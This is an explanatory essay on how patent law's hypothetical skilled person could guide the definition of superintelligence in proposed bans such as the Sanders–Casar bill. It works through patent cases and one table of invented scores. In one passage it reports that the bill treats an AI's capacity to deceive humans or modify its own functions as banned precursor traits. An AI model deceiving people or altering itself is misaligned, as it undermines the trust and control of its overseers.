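# The person skilled in the art as a precedent for defining superintelligence

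## Patent law's skilled person and the human yardstick in superintelligence bans

The person skilled in the art is a hypothetical practitioner used in patent law to judge whether an invention deserves a patent. Suppose a company applies for a patent on a new bicycle brake. The examiner asks whether the brake would have been obvious on a particular date to a brake engineer of ordinary skill, rather than to its inventor, a cyclist or the examiner. American lawyers call this figure the PHOSITA or POSITA, for "person having ordinary skill in the art"; "skilled person" is the shorter European name. The tribunal constructs the person from evidence about the field. The level of skill consists of the training, experience, knowledge and ordinary creativity that the tribunal attributes to that person.

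Legislators who want to ban superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most or nearly all domains, have also started to write a human comparator into law. A human comparator is the human, real or hypothetical, whose performance a legal test uses as its measure. Patent tribunals have used one, the person skilled in the art, for about 175 years, and they have had to decide which human they meant, in which field and at what date. That experience is why the two are compared here, but the comparison is only an analogy. A patent ruling would not bind a court interpreting an AI statute, and judges developed the skilled person to sort inventions rather than to measure minds.

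### What a patent is, and why being new is not enough

A patent is a right that a state grants to an inventor for a limited time, usually twenty years from the filing date. The owner may stop others from making, using or selling the invention. In return, the inventor publishes how it works, so that anybody can use it once the patent runs out.

Most patent disputes are about the claims, the numbered sentences at the end of the document that define what the owner may keep others from doing. A claim is in effect a list of elements. A simplified claim might describe a clay door knob with a cavity that widens towards the bottom and a metal shank held in the cavity by molten metal that has hardened around it. A rival who sells a knob with all of those elements infringes the claim.

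Before granting the patent, an examiner compares the claim with the prior art, which is everything that counts as already known on the filing date, including older patents, journal articles, catalogues and products on sale. The examiner first checks for novelty. A claim lacks novelty only if a single item of prior art contains every one of its elements, so the test is easy to pass. If shops already sell metal knobs with exactly this cavity and shank, an inventor can pass it by making the same knob in clay, because no earlier item has all the claimed elements.

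A legal system that stopped there would grant one patent for the clay knob and another for the same knob in glass. Each patent would bar other knob-makers from making something they would have come up with themselves as soon as a customer wanted it, and the public would gain nothing it was not about to get anyway. Americans saw this problem early. The Patent Act of 1793 excluded inventions that merely changed the form or proportions of a machine. In an 1813 letter, Thomas Jefferson, who had sat on the first American patent board, added the rule that a change of material should not earn a patent, and gave the example of a comb made of iron instead of horn.

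Those rules are about objects, though, and no list of forbidden changes can cover every case. Modern patent law relies on a more general ground for refusal, obviousness. Even if an invention is new, the claim fails if the skilled person would have found the invention obvious in light of the prior art.

### From the "skilful mechanic" to section 103

John Hotchkiss and two partners held an 1841 American patent on door knobs made of clay or porcelain, and they sued a rival named Greenwood for infringing it. The shank, the cavity and the method of fastening one in the other were already known. The trial judge told the jury that the patent was void if fitting the known shank to a clay knob took no more ingenuity than an ordinary mechanic in the trade possessed. The jury found for Greenwood, and in *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851) the Supreme Court upheld the instruction. Justice Samuel Nelson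 measured the patentees' work against the skill of "an ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business" and concluded that "the improvement is the work of the skilful mechanic, not that of the inventor".

Nelson conceded that the clay knob might well be better and cheaper than the metal one. Justice Levi Woodbury, who dissented, thought the case should have depended almost entirely on whether the new article was better and cheaper than what came before. If it was, he considered the mechanic's skill irrelevant. The disagreement matters for any law that must separate the ordinary from the extraordinary. Woodbury would have compared one knob with another, without reference to human ability, whereas the majority compared the knob with what a certain kind of person could do, so it had to describe that person.

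For the next hundred years judges did not apply the mechanic standard very consistently. They spoke of a requirement of "invention", which Judge Learned Hand described in 1950 as "as fugitive, impalpable, wayward, and vague a phantom" as any in the law. The level of skill they required also varied. In *Cuno Engineering v. Automatic Devices* (1941), a case about an automatic cigarette lighter for cars, the Supreme Court required a "flash of creative genius" and held that the skill of the trade was not enough. Read literally, this meant an inventor had to resemble a genius, rather than just outdo the mechanic, and had to have the idea in a flash.

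Congress replied in the Patent Act of 1952. Section 103, still in force with amendments, bars a patent if the claimed invention as a whole would have been obvious in light of the prior art, at the relevant date, "to a person having ordinary skill in the art" to which it belongs. Under the section's second sentence, how someone made the invention cannot count against it. According to the drafters' note, it does not matter whether the invention came "from long toil and experimentation or from a flash of genius". The Supreme Court set out how to apply the section in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966) and revised part of that method in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007). The same hypothetical person is central to both cases.

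The equivalent requirement in Europe is the inventive step. Under Article 56 of the European Patent Convention, signed in 1973, an invention involves an inventive step if, given the state of the art, it is "not obvious to a person skilled in the ...". European examiners use a somewhat different method, but the TRIPS agreement, the main world treaty on intellectual property, lets its members treat "inventive step" and "non-obvious" as synonyms.

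### The human yardstick in the superintelligence proposals

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", lasting until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The preamble describes superintelligence as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the call in the findings of a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres.

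A loose definition is a bigger problem in a criminal statute than in a petition. In September 2026 Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would criminalize superintelligence. Its definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill with a similar aim, as Pinsent Masons reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

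On 3 September Sanders and Casar proposed, in a short summary titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, to ban any system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. They had not yet released the full text, as Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, their press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead referred to "an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The bill as introduced appears to follow the later wording. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, in The Standard, describes the bill's target as AI that surpasses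 human cognitive abilities across most fields.

Removing the word "match" matters because people in the field commonly distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would equal human reasoning. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) makes this distinction. A ban on systems that match people is therefore also a ban on AGI. On 3 September, the day of the first summary, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, as NDTV reported in *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). Brockman was promoting his own company's product, and no tribunal has tested the claim. But if he was right, the first definition would have covered a model already on its way to customers, while the second might not have.

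Sanders used another yardstick in his own post on X that day, calling superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human". The four descriptions compare as follows.

| Wording | Which humans | How wide a range | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | "all humans" | "essentially all cognitive tasks" | "significantly" |
| Summary by Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | "human", with no further detail | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | a tie is enough |
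| Sanders's post on X, in NDTV | "any human" | no range given | "smarter" |
| Press release of 23 September 2026, in the Orlando Advocate | "human", with no further detail | "most domains" | any excess |

Ordinary usage will not settle what a definition leaves unclear. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that, in the same week, President Trump announced that United States government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Used that way, the term would cover even a spam filter, so a ban would have to rely entirely on its own definition.

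Some of the bill's other thresholds don't compare the system with a human. A system also counts as superintelligence if it has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, however it compares with people on ordinary tasks. The temporary pause on advanced AI would depend on the amount of computation used in training. The Standard gives the House bill's general threshold as 10²⁵ operations, which the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The bill would also ban systems with what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The uplift criterion does require a human comparator, because uplift is help beyond what a person could manage without the system.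 Somebody therefore has to decide who that person is and what other resources they have.

The bill is a long way from becoming law. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Both went to committee, and the bill was still there when Tom's Guide described its provisions in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends. Sanders intends to reintroduce this one when the next Congress convenes in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, and the sponsors could then change its wording again.

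### What a human comparator has to settle

"Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of an average adult, a competent professional, the best specialist alive, or a whole research institute. An adult picked at random would probably fail at planning the synthesis of a drug, reading a chest X-ray, and drafting a commercial lease, so a system could exceed her in most professional domains without being good at any of them. Sanders's "smarter than any human" would require a system to beat the leading chemist at chemistry and the leading radiologist at radiology. A definition could also compare the system with the same person in every domain or with a different person in each. Section 103 does the latter, using a practitioner of ordinary skill in the field of the invention.

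TechRadar points out that computers have exceeded human abilities in certain specialised tasks for decades. Breadth therefore separates superintelligence from a chess program, and to apply "most domains" a regulator needs a list of domains and a way of counting them. Suppose a system beats people in six of the ten domains on the list, which is most of them. If the regulator splits each of the other four in two, as one might split medicine into diagnosis and surgery planning, the same system beats people in only six of fourteen domains and is legal. A patent tribunal has an easier task because it needs only the field to which the claimed invention belongs, although parties dispute that as well.

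A comparison between AI and a skilled human depends on which tools the human may use. It would be odd to test an engineer without her software, but AI tools are harder to deal with. If she may use the system under test, she can copy its answers, so every system matches her and none can exceed her. That would make the human half of the ban empty under the 23 September wording, and would extend the ban to nearly any general-purpose model under the 3 September wording. If she may use only older AI systems, the bar rises each time a developer releases a new one. If she may use no AI, the law would compare AI with a way of working that is becoming less common. None of the four wordings addresses this problem, and patent lawyers have been arguing about their own version of it since at least 2019.

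A definition that compares AI systems with people needs a date, because what people can do changes with what they know. An AI system may find a new method of proof in one year, and students may learn it from a textbook two years later. A moving comparator is one whose abilities the law updates as knowledge and tools spread. Under a moving comparator, a system that was unlawful on release might later become lawful without being altered, because people had caught up with it or learned from it. If the comparator were instead frozen at the date of enactment, it would gradually stop matching the abilities of living people. Patent law fixes a separate date for each patent, so the skilled person is updated from one patent to the next. The bill's sponsors have considered updating for computation, since the 10²⁵ figure can be revised annually, but their published definitions of superintelligence contain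 no date.

The definitions differ on how far a system must surpass human performance. The Statement's "significantly" at least excludes very small margins. Of the two September definitions, one covers a system that only matches human performance, and the other covers a system that exceeds it by any amount. Both also leave open how to measure performance. If a system translates only as well as a professional translator but a thousand times faster, it exceeds human performance only if speed counts as part of performance. A developer could reasonably read the wording either way.

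Officials and juries may both have to decide whether a system meets the bill's definition, but under different standards of proof. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans to the new department before development begins, so an official may have to judge a system that does not yet exist. The bill also carries prison terms for some reckless violations, so a jury may have to judge an existing system. An official can rely on a forecast or put the burden of proof on the company. A prosecutor in an American criminal court has to prove the elements of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and would need evidence of what humans can do as well as what the machine can do.

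Section 103 covers the first, second and fourth of these questions by specifying a person of ordinary skill, in the art to which the invention pertains, at a stated date. Its only guidance on margin is the word "obvious", and it does not address tools or the burden of proof. Congress left the rest to other provisions and to the tribunals, which have had to work it out case by case, beginning with who the practitioner is.

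## How courts choose the field and the level of skill

An American tribunal defines the skilled person in two steps. It first identifies the invention's field, then decides how much training and experience an ordinary worker in that field had on the relevant date. Both are questions of fact, so the parties argue over them with documents and expert witnesses. A mistake at either step can reverse the outcome of a case.

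### Naming the field

Courts usually name the field by describing a job. In *KSR v. Teleflex*, the invention was an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor, and the trial court's skilled person was someone familiar with pedal control systems for vehicles. *People Having Ordinary Skills in the Arts* (Traficonte and Armstrong, 2024) gives this example and many others. In a 2023 dispute, the skilled person had experience designing firearms or their accessories. In a 2016 dispute, the skilled person designed pitching machines and dealt with the suppliers of their motor controls.

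A court can usually describe the skilled person's job in more than one way. The trial court in *KSR*, for example, might have called the field automotive electronics. A person skilled in that field would have considered the sensor routine but been less familiar with the pedal mechanism, and might have taken a different view of combining them.

A company that wants a court to strike down a patent argues that the skilled person is a highly trained specialist in the exact field of the invention, because more things are obvious to such a person. The patent's owner argues for a generalist, as close to a layperson as the judge will accept. A superintelligence ban would create a similar incentive for a developer, who would want its system compared with the most capable human possible because the system would be less likely to exceed that person.

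The field also affects which documents count as prior art. The United States Patent and Trademark Office's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) allow examiners to use prior art from the inventor's own field, and from other fields if it is reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem. Judges can disagree about what is pertinent. Patents Post-Grant's *Setting the Level of Skill May be Critical in Niche Arts* describes a split decision of the Federal Circuit, the specialised court that hears American patent appeals. The older documents in that case were about sealing a container with a resealable cap so that it held fluid under pressure. The majority thought a person of ordinary skill would see this as close enough to the invention's problem. Judge Moore dissented, stressing that the parties still disputed the level of skill and that the patent office's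 board had made no finding on it. Her objection seems good, because if the skilled person's view decides which neighbouring fields are relevant, somebody must first establish who that person is.

### Setting the level

The usual American list of factors for the level of skill has five entries:

- the type of problems that people in the field encounter;
- the solutions they have already found;
- how quickly they innovate;
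- how sophisticated the technology is;
- how much education active workers in the field have.

An older version of the list, from *Environmental Designs v. Union Oil* (1983), also included the inventor's education, which the patent office's guidelines leave out.

The factors are fairly intuitive. If solving the field's problems takes laboratory trials, the skilled person is probably a researcher. If most people in the field have doctorates, so does the skilled person. But the factors have no set weights. According to the guidelines, some may be absent and one or two may dominate. An examiner may also rely on her own technical expertise. An appeal panel at the USPTO noted that neither the statute nor the Supreme Court's test prescribes a format for the finding, and that the evidence varies widely from case to case. Patent Docs' *Daiichi Sankyo Co. v. Apotex, Inc* (2007), a post on a patent-law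 blog, complained that later decisions had "added little nuance" to the list.

Courts usually settle on a degree plus some years of experience. In *Hologic v. Minerva Surgical* (2019), which involved electrosurgical devices that treat tissue with an electric current, the skilled person had the equivalent of a bachelor's degree in biomedical, electrical or mechanical engineering, or a related field, and at least two to three years' work on such devices. In a 2020 case about a multiple sclerosis drug, the skilled person had a medical degree, three years of training in neurology and three years of treating patients with the disease.

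These findings describe the engineer's qualifications but don't specify which problems she can solve, how long she may spend on each, how often she makes mistakes, or what software she uses. Durie and Lemley (2008), in *A Realistic Approach to the Obviousness of Inventions*, observe that lawyers rarely do more than outline the skilled person's qualifications, which leaves that person "curiously disconnected from the inquiry" he or she is supposed to perform.

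Patent judges can define the skilled person by education and experience alone because expert witnesses testify about how someone with those qualifications would have understood a particular document. A regulator enforcing a ban on AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance" would also need to know how well the human performs, and two engineers with the same degree and three years of experience may perform very differently.

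### Ordinary ability, complete knowledge

American tribunals presume that the skilled person, whose ability is only ordinary, knows all the relevant prior art. Judge Giles Rich, who helped draft the 1952 Patent Act, pictured an inventor at work in his shop with every earlier document hanging on the walls around him. Durie and Lemley point out that the presumption covers even some prior art that was secret at the time, so no real person could meet the standard. The World Intellectual Property Organization's guidelines for patent offices, the *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines*, similarly describe a hypothetical person of ordinary skill who is aware of the common general knowledge in the field.

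The usual defence of this odd mixture is that if an old journal article made the invention an easy next step, the public already had what it needed, even if few engineers had read the article. Durie and Lemley disagree and would ask what scientists in the field actually know and believe, though they accept that this would make patents easier to get in some respects. The disagreement is about whether the test should protect what is publicly available or describe how real people work.

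A superintelligence ban could compare AI systems either with a real practitioner or with patent law's figure, who is presumed to know all the literature in the field. Large AI models have absorbed far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime, which alone gives them an advantage over a real chemist. They would have no such advantage over a chemist presumed to know the whole chemical literature, and to surpass that chemist they would have to reason better with what they know. A ban that used patent law's figure would therefore cover fewer systems than one that used a living practitioner of the same ability.

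### Why inventors are not the measure

American courts judge whether an invention is obvious from the viewpoint of a conventional thinker in the field, not an inventor. The standard authority is *The Standard Oil Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1985), a Federal Circuit decision written by Judge Rich. Standard Oil owned a patent on a process for converting the industrial chemical acrylonitrile into another, acrylamide. The appeal court agreed with the trial judge that the process was obvious, according to the Federal Circuit's later decision in *The Dow Chemical Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1987). In a passage that Durie and Lemley quote, Rich described the skilled person as one who "thinks along the line of conventional wisdom in the art". This person does not set out to innovate, whether by patient and often expensive research or by extraordinary insight.

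The test is supposed to single out the work of inventors. If a tribunal gives the skilled person the inventor's own abilities, it has assumed somebody who could make the invention, and she will tend to find it obvious. Durie and Lemley give the example of *Sud-Chemie v. CSP Technologies* (2006), in which a trial court in Indiana decided that the skilled person had a doctorate. The court relied partly on testimony that the technology was missing from the scientific literature, so it would have taken a scientist with a doctorate to work it out. Durie and Lemley argue that this reasoning, taken to its logical extreme, would make many inventions obvious.

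A regulator could make the same mistake with an AI system. Suppose a system designs proteins, and she chooses the person to compare it with by looking for someone who designs them equally well. The better the system is, the more exceptional that person has to be, and as long as such a person exists, the system never counts as exceeding human performance. To avoid this, she has to choose the person before she looks at the system's results.

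Rich's description would also set a low standard for superintelligence. Someone who follows conventional wisdom and does not innovate is well below the best people in the field. The Statement on Superintelligence refers to systems that outperform "all humans", and a system could outperform Rich's practitioner in every field long before it outperformed everyone.

### When the level decides the case

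The Federal Circuit's decision in *Daiichi Sankyo v. Apotex* (2007) shows most clearly why the level of skill matters. The drug company Daiichi had a patent on treating ear infections by putting the antibiotic ofloxacin directly into the ear. Apotex wanted to sell a generic version of the drops, and Daiichi sued. Many antibiotics can damage the ear, so the question was whether it would have been obvious in April 1988 that ofloxacin was safe and effective there.

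The most important prior art was a 1986 article by a Dr Ganz. He had treated chronic middle-ear infections with drops of ciprofloxacin, a close relative of ofloxacin, and had seen no side effects. He also wrote that doctors should use drugs of this family only in difficult cases, and that only otologists (ear specialists) should administer them.

The trial judge decided that the skilled person was a paediatrician or general practitioner, since those doctors are often the first to treat an ear infection. The parties had given him little guidance, so he had looked at other cases about medical treatments. In one, about an osteoporosis drug, the skilled person was a doctor who treated osteoporosis. He then dismissed the Ganz article because it was meant for otologists, not general practitioners, and upheld the patent.

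The Federal Circuit reversed, noting that nobody had contested the level of skill in the osteoporosis case, so that case did not settle the question. Daiichi's patent was about creating an ear treatment. The inventors had tested ofloxacin on guinea pigs, which general practitioners do not normally do. A general practitioner could prescribe the drops but would not have known how to develop them. The court therefore chose a person who develops drugs and treatments for the ear, or an ear specialist with training in pharmaceutical formulations.

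Changing the person of ordinary skill from a general practitioner to a specialist was enough to make the invention obvious. The claims, the article and the testimony were the same as before. Apotex's expert had testified that someone of ordinary skill would read Ganz and think it highly likely that ofloxacin was safe in the middle ear too. Daiichi's expert had replied mainly that the article was not written for general practitioners, which no longer mattered. His only other argument was that the safety of one antibiotic cannot be inferred from that of another, and the court found this unsupported.

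The result seems right, but part of the reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Standard Oil*. The court relied on the credentials of the three inventors, who were a professor of ear, nose and throat medicine, a clinical development manager and an antibiotics researcher. Traficonte and Armstrong regard those credentials as the deciding factor, which may overstate their importance, because the court also considered the problem the inventors faced and the skill of other people in the field. Still, rejecting the general practitioner because he could not have developed the drops comes close to defining the skilled person as someone who could have made the invention. The court issued the opinion in July 2007 as nonbinding on later cases and reissued it in September as binding.

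### When nobody needs to state the level

Six years earlier, in *Shinpei Okajima v. Joel Bourdeau* (2001), the Federal Circuit had upheld a patent office board's decision that contained no finding on the level of skill. Two applicants were contesting a snowboard boot. Some earlier boots had a single pivot behind the heel, over the Achilles tendon, which let the rider lean sideways but restricted forward movement. Others had a pivot on each side of the ankle, which let the rider lean forward but restricted sideways movement. Bourdeau used one pivot between the tendon and the inner ankle bone, at an angle of 20 to 45 degrees from the boot's centre line, so that the rider could lean both ways. Okajima argued that this design was obvious and that the board had made a legal error by not stating the level of skill.

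The judges agreed that the level is important and that a tribunal should preferably state it. They described it as the "prism or lens" through which a tribunal views the prior art, and said that it keeps judges from relying on their own insight or on hindsight. But the omission was harmless in this case, because Okajima had told the board that there was no dispute that the level was high, and a lower finding would only have helped Bourdeau. If the boot was not obvious to a highly skilled designer, it could not have been obvious to a less skilled one.

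More generally, the court said, failing to make a finding on the level of skill is not a reversible error if the prior art itself reflects an appropriate level and nobody has shown a need for testimony. The law firm Klarquist's case digest, *Person Having Ordinary Skill In The Art (“PHOSITA”)*, includes a 2016 decision in which the Federal Circuit applied this rule again. *Daiichi* was different because the two candidates for the skilled person would have drawn opposite conclusions from the same article.

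### Different industries, different people

The level of skill also varies between industries. Burk and Lemley (2001), in *Is Patent Law Technology-Specific?*, argue that the Federal Circuit treated computer programmers as extremely skilled and biotechnologists as people who knew very little about their own field. A patent has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. If the law assumes a highly skilled person, the inventor can disclose less, but more inventions will be obvious.

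In *Northern Telecom v. Datapoint* (1990), the court called turning a fully specified idea into code "a mere clerical function to a skilled programmer". Software patents could therefore leave out the code. In biotechnology, the court demanded detailed disclosure but found inventions non-obvious even when the prior art contained a clear plan for making them. Burk and Lemley expected many narrow patents in biotechnology and fewer, broader ones in software. They thought the opposite might make more economic sense.

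They did not object to a skilled person who differs by industry, but to the court's failure to revise the picture of each industry it had formed in older cases as the industries changed. Their evidence is stronger for biotechnology than for software, where they rely largely on cases about disclosure and infer what the court would do about obviousness. The paper is also 25 years old and predates *KSR*. Still, the problem would apply to any regulator who had to set a human level in many fields. The regulator could easily overrate people in one field and underrate those in another, and a system might then exceed "human performance" in biology because the level for biologists had been set too low.

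Traficonte and Armstrong question whether the comparator should be one person. Among the American patents from 2022 that they studied, 75 per cent named at least two inventors and 34 per cent named at least four, whereas in 1970 only about one patent in three had more than one. They would replace the skilled person with a team of typical size and skills for the technology, which for the ofloxacin patent would mean three people. Some courts, mostly in drug cases, have described the skilled person as a member of a team, as someone with access to experts, or as a team, but Traficonte and Armstrong know of no case in which this changed the result. Comparing an AI system with a team instead of one person could easily change the result, because a hospital department can do things that no single doctor can.

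### Choosing a field for a general AI system

A patent tribunal can identify the field by reading the claims, since the invention is a specific product such as a pedal, a boot or an ear drop. A general AI system may draft a contract, read an X-ray and write software within an hour, so no single one of these is its field. A ban on superintelligence could name a human comparator for each domain and a rule for combining the results, or it could compare the system with the same generalist in every domain.

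The choice can change the verdict. The scores below are invented, and each is out of 100 on a test in that domain.

| Domain | AI system | Ordinary practitioner in that domain | Adult with no specialist training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting contracts | 80 | 70 | 35 |
| Reading chest X-rays | 70 | 75 | 10 |
| Programming | 98 | 70 | 20 |
| Planning drug synthesis | 60 | 70 | 5 |
| Scheduling a building site | 60 | 65 | 25 |
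| Average | 73.6 | 70 | 19 |

The system beats the untrained adult in all five domains, so a ban that uses untrained adults as the comparison would cover it. It beats the practitioners in only two. If the ban covers only systems that exceed practitioners in "most domains", the phrase used in the sponsors' press release of 23 September, the system is legal. But if the regulator compares averages, the system is banned because it scores 73.6 and the practitioners score 70.

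Both rules for combining the results have problems. Averaging allows a very high score in programming to make up for below-average work in three other domains. It also assumes that ten points in contract drafting are worth as much as ten points in radiology, which nobody has a good way to establish. Counting domains avoids these problems, but it treats a one-point win the same as a thirty-point win, and the result depends on how the regulator divides up the list. A third rule, requiring the system to win in every domain, is closest to the Statement's "essentially all cognitive tasks", but it would exempt a system that was far better than people at four of the tasks and slightly worse at the fifth.

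Using the untrained adult as the standard is simpler, because the regulator needs only one human level and the scores are so far apart that the rule for adding them up hardly matters. But the standard is so low that a system could meet it by scoring 40 in every domain. The regulator could choose a better-educated generalist, but she would then have to decide how much better educated, again without a field to guide her.

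In *Daiichi*, the invention drew on two fields, and the court defined another kind of generalist, a single person trained in both. The same approach to a general system would produce a human with professional training in contracts, radiology, programming, chemistry and construction. She would be far more capable than any real person, but her score in each field would be the same as the practitioner's, so the regulator would still need a rule for combining the scores.

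*Okajima* suggests when a regulator could avoid choosing a comparator. A system that beat the practitioners in all five domains would also beat the untrained adult, so the choice would not affect the verdict. The same is true of a system that lost to the untrained adult in every domain. The system in the table falls between these extremes, as the ofloxacin patent did, so the verdict depends on which comparator the law has chosen.

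## How courts get from a level of skill to a finding of obviousness

In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court case about the accelerator pedal, nobody seriously disputed who the skilled person was. She had a degree in mechanical engineering or equivalent industry experience, and she was familiar with pedal systems. The trial court thought the pedal was obvious to her, the Federal Circuit disagreed, and the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the trial court. The result changed because the courts disagreed about how to work out what the same person would have found obvious, whereas in *Daiichi* it changed because the appeal court chose a different person.

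### The three findings in *Graham*

The basic American method comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966). A tribunal first makes three findings of fact:

- what the relevant prior art contains;
- how the claimed invention differs from it;
- what level of skill is ordinary in the field.

The court then decides, as a question of law, whether the invention was obvious. It may also consider objective evidence from outside the hypothetical, such as commercial success, a long-unmet need, or failed attempts by others.

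The patent in *Graham* covered a plough clamp. The shanks that held the plough's chisels kept breaking in rocky soil, and Graham had already patented a clamp that let a shank spring upwards when it hit a stone. His newer version swapped the positions of the shank and a hinge plate, and he argued in court that the shank could now flex along its whole length. The Court replied that a designer who wanted more flex would stop confining the shank inside the hinge, and that there was only one other effective place to put it.

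Two appeal courts had judged this patent by the clamp's results. One upheld it because the clamp produced an old result more cheaply or advantageously, and the other struck it down because the clamp produced no new result. Judging by his opinion in *Hotchkiss*, Justice Woodbury would have approved of the first test. The Supreme Court rejected both tests and returned to asking what would have been obvious to the skilled person.

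But two judges can agree on all three findings and still disagree about whether the invention was obvious. The Court expected judges to handle this difficulty case by case, as they do with negligence, where they compare a defendant with a hypothetical reasonable person. It was confident that strict use of the method would produce the "uniformity and definiteness" that Congress wanted.

### A reason to combine

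The hardest cases involve inventions that combine parts that were already known, as nearly all inventions do. In *United States v. Adams*, a companion case to *Graham*, the inventor had made a battery with water instead of acid and electrodes of magnesium and cuprous chloride. Earlier publications warned of risks in using such electrodes, but the combination worked unexpectedly well, and the Court upheld the patent. A finding of obviousness therefore requires a reason why the skilled person would have combined the parts, in addition to evidence that each part was already known.

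The Federal Circuit turned this idea into the "teaching, suggestion, or motivation" test. A combination was obvious only if the challenger could show some motivation or suggestion to combine the earlier teachings, which could come from the prior art, the nature of the problem, or the skilled person's own knowledge. Haque, Rose and DeSetto (2024), in *The Non-Obvious Razor & Generative AI*, say that many courts applied the test so rigidly that they tied the skilled person to explicit teachings in the prior art. She could read all of the prior art but could hardly draw a conclusion of her own. They quote the patent scholar John Barton, who wrote that the skilled person "simply isn't very bright" if the resulting patents were not obvious to her.

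### How the stricter test saved the pedal

A traditional accelerator pedal pulls a cable that opens the engine's throttle. Short drivers may struggle to reach it, so from the 1970s inventors designed pedals that drivers could move closer. In the 1990s carmakers began to control throttles by computer, so the pedal needed an electronic sensor to transmit its position. Steven Engelgau's patent, which Teleflex licensed, combined the two developments. Its claim 4 covered an adjustable pedal with a sensor at a pivot that stays in place when the driver adjusts the pedal's position, and most of these features were already known.

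| Earlier design | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Asano's patent | An adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, but no sensor |
| Redding's patent | An adjustable pedal whose pivot moves with it |
| The '936 patent | A sensor on a pivot in the pedal assembly, instead of in the engine |
| Smith's patent | A sensor on a fixed part of the pedal assembly, to stop its wires chafing |
| The '068 patent and Chevrolet's 1994 trucks | A separate sensor that a manufacturer could attach to a pedal |
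| Rixon's patent | An adjustable pedal with a sensor in the footpad, where the wires chafed |

The patent office had refused a broader claim that did not require a fixed pivot, rejecting it as an obvious combination of Redding and Smith. It allowed claim 4 because that claim required a fixed pivot. Engelgau had not listed Asano's patent, so the office did not consider an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot.

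KSR, a rival manufacturer, added a standard sensor to its own adjustable pedal for General Motors trucks, and Teleflex sued. The trial judge found that Asano's pedal had everything in claim 4 except the sensor. He also thought KSR had met the suggestion test, because the industry was bound to combine sensors with adjustable pedals, Rixon had already combined them, and Smith had shown how to stop the chafing.

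The Federal Circuit held that the district judge had not been strict enough. It required a specific reason to attach a sensor to the support bracket of Asano's pedal, and it considered only documents that addressed the precise problem Engelgau was trying to solve, which was to make a smaller, simpler and cheaper electronic pedal. Asano had designed his pedal to need the same force in every position, Rixon had not solved the wire chafing, and Smith had not worked on adjustable pedals. The court set aside each document and so found no reason to combine them. It also held that Teleflex's expert statements, one of which called the pedal a "simple, elegant, and novel combination of features", were enough to require a trial.

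Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, rejected this reasoning. A claim is invalid if it covers something that was obvious for any reason, and any known need in the field can supply that reason, so Engelgau's own purpose did not matter. A designer also would not ignore Asano's pedal just because Asano had been working on another problem, since people often find new uses for familiar things.

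Kennedy then worked through the choices a designer would have faced. Computer-controlled throttles were becoming standard, so the designer had good reason to upgrade existing pedals. She would learn from the '936 patent to put the sensor on the pedal assembly, from Smith to keep it off the footpad, and from Rixon's chafing wires to mount it on a part that does not move. The most obvious such part was a pivot, and Asano's pedal had a fixed one.

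### Ordinary creativity and what is obvious to try

Kennedy described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". She can draw inferences, use common sense, and fit several patents together like pieces of a puzzle. This is hard to reconcile with Judge Rich's conventional thinker, who does not set out to innovate. The two descriptions are compatible if ordinary creativity covers only steps with predictable results, and uncertain research is the work of inventors, but the Court did not define the boundary precisely. In practice, the Court made the skilled person more capable without changing her degree or her years of experience.

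The Court also revived an argument that the Federal Circuit had dismissed, that a combination can be obvious because it was obvious to try. The argument requires a design need or market pressure to solve a problem, and "a finite number of identified, predictable solutions" within the skilled person's technical grasp. If she tries the known options and one works as expected, the result is probably the product of ordinary skill. Kennedy said only that being obvious to try "might" show obviousness in that case.

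Suppose customers want a glue that sets faster, and chemists know four hardeners that speed up glues of this type. A chemist who tries all four and finds that the third works has done routine work. If there are ten thousand candidates and no way to predict which will succeed, finding the right one may be an invention. Ten thousand is still a finite number, so "finite" has to mean something like "few enough to try". How many that is depends partly on the tools available, which now include AI.

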